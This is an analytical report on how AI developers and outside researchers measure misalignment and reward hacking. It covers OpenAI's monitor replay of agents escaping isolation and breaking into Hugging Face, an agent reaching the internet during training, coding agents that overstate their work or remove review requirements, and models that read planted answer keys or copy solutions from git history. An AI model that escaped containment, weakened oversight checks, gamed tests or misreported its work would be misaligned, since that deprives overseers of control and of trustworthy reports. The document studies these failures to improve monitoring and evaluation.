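The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 began in an internal evaluation where OpenAI had not turned on its misalignment monitors. After expanding the monitoring system, OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behavior through it. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes this would have given responders enough time to intervene. Diario TI notes that no independent validation of the replay has been published.

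The replay shows that the new system can recognize this incident, which was an important one to catch. It is weak evidence that the system would recognize new incidents, because OpenAI redesigned it after studying this one. Its engineers could have adjusted the instructions and thresholds to catch these agents, even if they never tested the changes on the transcripts.

A single success would prove little even if the engineers had known nothing about the incident. A monitor that catches only one incident in 20 would have a 5% chance of passing one test. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 90% of incidents, a developer would need 29 detections in 29 independent tests. A developer could get closer to that standard by designing the monitor using some recorded incidents and testing it on the rest. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports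 of unexpected or concerning behavior, and cases like these could be used for testing if the engineers had not already used them to design the monitor.

The replay also does not separate the effect of redesigning the monitors from the effect of turning them on. Running the old monitors on the same transcripts would show how much the redesign added. If the old monitors had also raised an alert within an hour, the main lesson would be about coverage rather than monitor design.

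Some alerts pause the agent automatically, but the others help only if someone acts on them in time. Under the rules OpenAI described in October, evaluations can call on people only during working hours, so an alert on a Friday evening might wait until Monday morning. That could be longer than the 30 hours of warning in the replay.

In the September incident, an agent in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors raised an alert within about 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused this kind of training for its most advanced models while it strengthened containment.

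This is better evidence than the replay because the monitors ran before the outcome was known. But Mediafax reports that OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours, which led it to revise its response procedures. Measuring only detection time would have missed most of this delay. OpenAI also searched for similar cases and found some that the monitors had rated less severe than it expected. The 15-minute figure therefore applies to an incident that the system caught and doesn't measure how quickly, or how often, it catches others.

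The incidents a developer reports are not a random sample either. To estimate the monitors' sensitivity from them, the developer would have to list every known case, including those found by other means, and publish the share that the monitors flagged in time. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators working inside a developer should check claims of this kind. Two of the six claims they propose checking are that monitors cover every internal deployment and that they would detect a rogue agent.

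### How Anthropic's monitoring differs

Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) describes Anthropic's practice as of July 15, 2026, based on the company's August risk report. Anthropic reviews transcripts of internal use after the fact, using monitor models weaker than the ones they check. A separate monitor searches Anthropic's training data for reward hacking. Anthropic says that most of its high-risk internal use is monitored, but publishes no percentages.

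Delayed review makes it harder to stop an incident but not to measure a rate. The developer can choose its sample carefully, wait for human labels and apply the same version of a monitor to two models' transcripts. A weaker model may be a less sensitive monitor, but the developer may have more reason to trust it than another copy of the model being checked.

Anthropic reviews some of its traffic only by sampling 0.2% of it. That traffic included the incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. At this rate, a single serious act has a one-in-500 chance of entering the sample, and a behavior has to occur about 1,500 times to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. With OpenAI's 5% sample, it has to occur 59 times. OpenAI's sample has a different role, however, because it supplements a screen that has already examined all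 the traffic. OpenAI's monitors were not running during the July evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

Anthropic says it does not train its models against its reward-hacking monitor, and OpenAI takes a similar approach. When a training sample triggers OpenAI's monitors, OpenAI keeps the sample in training with its reward unchanged, so that the model does not learn to hide its hacks. But the model still earns the reward for the hack, so the developer has to correct the task or the reward itself to stop the hacking.

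Even then, some pressure to avoid the monitor can remain. OpenAI tracks misalignment flags during training and uses them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. This is sensible, but a developer that repeatedly kept the runs with the fewest flags would favor models whose hacks go undetected as well as models that hack less. The developer could check for this by remeasuring the monitor's sensitivity on each model it keeps.

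## Comparisons by outsiders: public transcripts and independent tests

Customers, regulators and independent researchers rarely see the private traffic behind developers' published rates. They also can't use those rates to compare companies, because each company chooses its own tests and graders. Outsiders can instead study conversations that users have made public, or write their own tests and run them on every company's models.

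### Coding sessions that users made public

In August 2026, the research group Transluce estimated how often coding agents misbehave in real work. Its paper, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, covers about 8,600 sessions, roughly 5,000 from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

Transluce measured overselling and evading monitoring, two behaviors that can be forms of reward hacking. An agent oversells when it leads the user to believe its work is more complete or better checked than the transcript supports, for instance by reporting that tests pass when it never ran them. It evades monitoring when it weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission, for instance by deleting a failing test or skipping a required review. Under Transluce's rules, this still counts as evasion even if the agent tells the user about it or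 restores the check afterward.

A case is severe if the misbehavior is flagrant or has serious consequences. In one example, an agent removed a repository's requirement that a reviewer approve changes, merged its own code, which went live, and then restored the requirement.

| Share of sessions | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, any severity | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
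| Monitor evasion, any severity | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Transluce's headline figure of around 2% for each behavior therefore applies only to SWE-chat. Across both sets of sessions, the rates of severe cases would be about 1.1%.

Claude Opus 5 labeled the sessions using instructions that another Claude model had drafted from a description and examples. Transluce rewrote the instructions after checking severe cases in 100 random sessions and comparing the labels with a small hand-labeled set. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe label, and Transluce revised the instructions again where it found the objections convincing. This procedure should reduce false alarms, but it does not check for severe cases the grader missed. Transluce does not publish the grader's sensitivity or specificity.

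The grader found almost no severe cases in more than 3,600 sessions from Transluce's own work, so it rarely flags severe cases falsely in sessions of that kind. This is some indirect evidence about its specificity, but SWE-chat sessions may be harder to judge because they come from many projects with unfamiliar rules.

### Why the two sets of sessions differ so much

An agent can evade a check only if one exists, but Transluce's session total includes the many coding sessions with no required review or testing. One SWE-chat user, whose projects had detailed review rules, accounted for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases of monitor evasion. The other cases make up about 1.1% of SWE-chat sessions. A careful user who writes more rules can therefore have a higher measured rate than a careless user of the same agent.

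Session length matters too, because Transluce judges each session by its worst moment. If an agent misleads the user in a share m of its reports, the chance that a session with n independent reports contains at least one misleading report is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

With m at 1%, this is about 10% for a session with 10 reports and 39% for one with 50. If users give newer models longer tasks, the rate per session can rise even if each report is no more likely to be dishonest than before.

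Transluce warns that each model ran on a different, non-random part of the data, and that a reliable comparison would require replaying the same tasks. Overselling fell from 34.5% of sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 to 17.4% with Opus 4.7, but only 46 sessions used Opus 4.7. Monitor evasion rose from 6.0% with Opus 4.5 to 16.0% with Opus 4.6. If the sessions were independent, that increase would be too large for sampling noise to explain, but it could be due to a few users with strict review rules who mostly ran Opus 4.6.

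### Replaying public chats

An outsider can test a new chat model by replaying public conversations, as OpenAI does with private ones in deployment simulation. Sheahan and Carroll checked how well this works with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users agreed to share their conversations when they received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final responses to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehavior in these responses with the rates in each model's production traffic.

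For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the WildChat estimates were wrong by a factor of roughly three on average, which is better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old. Across all the models, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11. An estimate of 35 cases per 100,000 responses could therefore mean a real rate anywhere from about 3 to 380. The estimates are precise enough to separate common faults from very rare ones, but not to show whether a rate has doubled.

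Comparisons between models were also informative but unreliable. For each kind of misbehavior, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models by their WildChat rates and then by their production rates. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. An average this high would almost never occur by chance, but a customer who used WildChat to choose between two models would still sometimes pick the worse one.

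The estimates were least accurate for the six categories most connected with agents' work, which include lying about tools, misrepresenting completed work and calculator hacking. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. Old chats contain few long tasks or tool calls, so they offer few opportunities for these faults. But GPT-5.1's rate of calculator hacking was similar on WildChat and in production, so an outsider with the right grader could have measured that hack without private data.

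Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment grew only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Their test was easier than an outsider's would be, because they ran the models with OpenAI's full set of production safeguards.

They also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, asking GPT-5.4 to flag any response it considered misaligned. For 11 of these models they had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios. The two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Common faults probably determined the WildChat ranking, since a hack that occurs in 35 of every 100,000 responses would appear only three or four times in 10,000. An OpenAI grader might also favor OpenAI's models. Replacing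 GPT-5.4 with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and might share that bias.

### Gray Swan's comparison of companies

Purpose-built tests can concentrate on hacks that are rare in public chats. Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë* reports that on December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 safety tests. The reward hacking test has 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each had 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, and that models with public weights from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

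The news coverage doesn't describe the scenarios, the grader or the number of attempts. One scenario out of 25 is 4%, so to get a rate of 0.8%, Gray Swan must have run the scenarios more than once or given partial scores. If it ran each scenario equally often and excluded no runs, it must have made at least 29 attempts per scenario to get the published rates.

With 30 attempts at each of the 25 scenarios, or 750 runs per model, GPT-6.2 Astra would have hacked 6 times and each of the two Claude models 31 times. Chance would not explain that difference if the runs were independent (z = 4.2), but attempts at the same scenario tend to have similar outcomes. A model that hacked every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a hacking rate of 4.0%, so a single scenario could account for almost all of the difference.

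The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an example of such concentration. In an automated audit, Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection, tried to keep running without permission at a rate of 0.3. All of these cases came from one of the three scenarios for that behavior.

Gray Swan's ranking of its two worst performers, Grok and Gemini, is uncertain for the same reason. If each model either always or never hacked in a given scenario, the difference between their rates would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points, which is larger than the observed gap of 12. The gap between these two models and Claude is much too large for this error to explain, at least for scenarios like those Gray Swan chose.

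The comparison is less complete for Google. The coverage includes prompt-injection results for Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon but no reward hacking rate, so the result for Gemini 3.8 Flash may not apply to the company's other models.

Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes, but it has ties to companies in the ranking. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that Gray Swan introduced 12 of the 17 tests with Nvidia, whose models nevertheless did badly. OpenAI announced in August 2024 that Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, had joined its board. Neither connection shows that the results are biased, but others could check the results if Gray Swan published the scenarios and transcripts.

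According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. Competition could also lead developers to train on scenarios like the tracker's, which would make its rates less informative, as with Anthropic's training-style coding problems.

### One model with five hacking rates

Different tests can give very different hacking rates for the same model. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Sol from two papers. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran the model on three tests designed to measure hacking. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for hacks in runs that had passed ordinary benchmarks.

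| Test | What counts as a hack | Rate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| EvilGenie | Cheating on programming problems | At most 2% |
| Audit of Terminal-Bench 2.1 | A confirmed, deliberate hack on a passed task | 12.8% |
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench | Opening a planted solution or test file | 34.5% |
| Audit of SWE-Bench Pro | A confirmed, deliberate hack on a passed task | 68.3% |
| ImpossibleBench | Passing a test that contradicts the task | 78–100% |

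The EvilGenie and ImpossibleBench rates are the ranges Roth and colleagues give for four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with 100 samples per model. The two audits count only tasks the model passed, so they exclude failed attempts to cheat.

Much of the variation comes from the tasks. In ImpossibleBench, as in Anthropic's impossible coding tasks, an honest program cannot pass all the tests, so anything that makes a program more likely to pass also raises the hacking rate. When honest success is possible, there is less to gain from cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-tool tasks that offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The highest rate for any model was 13.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 never took a shortcut. On Anthropic's impossible tasks, without a prompt against cheating, the same two models hacked more than half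 the time.

Hacking rates also depend on what a model can see and reach. Luo and colleagues cite METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 30.4% of runs on one set of research tasks, RE-Bench, but in only 0.7% on another, HCAST, possibly because the model could see the scoring function in RE-Bench. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code.

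In SWE-Bench Pro, an agent has to fix a problem in a real code repository, and the usual shortcut is to find the published solution. The original programmers' fix may still be in the repository's git history, its record of past and later versions, and an agent with internet access can also look for it online. Luo and colleagues report that Cursor audited 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and found that the model looked up the solution in the public project in 57% of them and took it from the git history in 9%. Blocking both routes would reduce this kind of hacking without changing the model.

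Some researchers would not call an internet search cheating unless the task forbids it. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) reprints instructions for a grader to look for tampering with tests or copying from the solution folder. It adds paragraphs by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Under these paragraphs, finding the answer outside the test environment, by web search or download, also counts as a hack. A grader using only the original instructions might have passed many of the searches that Cursor counted as hacks.

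### Reading an answer key, using it and admitting it

Roth and colleagues used access records to detect hacks instead of relying on a grader's judgment. For the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, they placed the reference solution and the tests in a folder called "admin" and used software to record every access to it. This method makes false alarms very unlikely, but it misses any hack that does not involve the folder.

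In Roth and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of runs, while Luo and colleagues confirmed hacks on only 12.8% of the Terminal-Bench tasks it passed. The planted folder made cheating easier, and the two studies defined a hack differently. Roth and colleagues counted opening a planted file as a hack, whereas Luo and colleagues required evidence that the agent had knowingly used an illegitimate method and had affected its score or tried to.

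The Beam report describes a case that the two definitions would probably classify differently. Beam read a protected answer key after working out the answers, and the key did not change what it submitted. In another borderline case, Claude Opus 5 read the planted tests in one of Roth and colleagues' tasks, told the user that it had matched its solution to them, and offered to start again without the file.

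Roth and colleagues describe the notice in the folder as a sign not to explore it, but the text they print only states what the files are for. Without an added instruction, an agent that opens the files violates the designer's intent but breaks no explicit rule. Adding instructions reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate considerably, to 15.9% with a general warning to avoid unintended solutions, 5.7% with a warning about an information leak, and zero when the model was told not to access solution or test files.

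Gemini 3.1 Pro responded much less to the instructions. Its rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with the general warning, although the increase could be due to chance (z = 1.6). It still read the folder in 16.3% of runs when instructed not to. As with Anthropic's anti-hack prompt, a customer may find it more useful to know how a model responds to an instruction than to know its rate without one.

Researchers can add a similar rule to ImpossibleBench. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) tells agents not to special-case the tests and lets them write "ABORT" and explain the problem instead, so a hack clearly breaks an instruction.

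Requiring evidence of intent makes some reward hacks harder to count. Rogero quotes Thaman's finding that 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the chain of thought. In the other 28%, a grader would have to infer intent from the agent's actions. If a newer model writes less about its plans, as GPT-6 Astra does, fewer of its hacks will meet the evidence requirement.

The labels are also uncertain. In Luo and colleagues' study, two authors independently labeled 39 runs as legitimate passes, unearned passes or hacks, and they disagreed on eight. The automated graders matched the human label on all 31 runs where the two authors agreed, but that check left out the hardest cases.

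### Whether newer models hack more

The tests that Roth and colleagues ran are poorly suited to tracking changes in reward hacking. Four recent models all hacked on at least 78% of ImpossibleBench tasks and at most 2% of EvilGenie tasks, which leaves little room to measure a further rise on ImpossibleBench or a further fall on EvilGenie.

SpecBench instead measures the gap between the pass rates of an agent's program on visible and hidden tests. If a program passes 95% of the visible tests and 75% of the hidden ones, the gap is 20 points. As with Anthropic's hidden tests, ordinary bugs as well as special-casing can widen this gap. It could therefore narrow because newer models write better code, even if they cheat as often as before.

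Luo and colleagues provide the clearest series across several models. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that all the compared models had passed, confirmed hacking rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, and from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

The rise is much too large to be chance. The newer Claude model hacked on 25 tasks where the older one did not, and the older one hacked on one task where the newer one did not. The evidence for Claude is weaker on Terminal-Bench, where the rise from 1.5% for Opus 4.8 to 4.5% for Opus 5 is consistent with a change from one task to three out of 67.

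Even the large rise on SWE-Bench Pro does not show that newer models were more willing to cheat. The share of tasks on which a model hacks is roughly

a · d · u

where a is the share of tasks with an opening, d is the chance that the model finds the opening, and u is the chance that it uses one it has found. Suppose 90% of tasks have an opening, and both models use 80% of those they find. If the older model finds a third of the openings, it hacks on 24% of tasks. If the newer one finds them all, it hacks on 72%. This would produce almost the same rise as between Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, without any change in willingness.

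The later fall is also hard to attribute to one cause. Most of it came from hacks that used the git history, which fell from 84 for GPT-5.6 Sol to one for Astra across five benchmarks. Copying a solution from git leaves evidence in the commands, so missing chain of thought probably doesn't explain such a large drop. But Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to git history or the internet, and they decline to attribute the result to better alignment. If fewer openings were available to Astra, then *a* fell instead of *u*.

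Counting only passed tasks affects the comparison less. When a model stops cheating on a task and fails it, that task drops out of the model's total. Luo and colleagues checked the effect of this by comparing Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on only the 36 tasks that both passed. Fable 5 had hacked on 67% of them and Fable 5.1 on 11%, so most of the fall remains.

Other tests do not all rank the models in the same order. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 hacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 on Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, but less often than any of them on ImpossibleBench. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) offers a partial explanation: the task largely determines whether agents hack, and the model determines how. Of 24 hacks by GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in its tests, 22 involved writing training data from test questions. GPT models rarely did this, and three of their four hacks involved repeating a training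 run with different random settings and keeping the best result. A benchmark that checks only for training data written from test questions would therefore make the GPT models look better than one that also checks for repeated runs.

### Deciding what a hacked pass is worth

A benchmark score also depends on how the evaluator treats hacks. In Luo and colleagues' SWE-Bench Pro comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 104 tasks and Astra passed 96, but counting tasks with a confirmed hack as failures lowers Sol's total to 33 and leaves Astra's at 96.

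Neither rule measures how well Sol could do without hacking. Counting a hack as a pass credits Sol with work it did not do, and counting it as a failure assumes Sol could not have done the work. If Astra's 96 tasks are among Sol's 104, Astra passed at least 63 of the 71 tasks on which Sol hacked, with no confirmed hacks. That would mean many of those tasks can be solved without hacking, and Sol might have solved some of them that way too.

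For Claude, counting hacks as failures may be more accurate. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had hacked on 12 of those 13. Fable 5.1 apparently could not solve those 12 without hacking, and Fable 5 may not have been able to either.

The best test is to remove the shortcut and run the model again. Luo and colleagues did this for three tasks and found that blocking the recorded shortcut was not always enough. On one task, they removed the solution from the git history, and repeating the old hack no longer worked. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts read it. After they deleted the copy, none of four further attempts reached the protected material, and one passed honestly.
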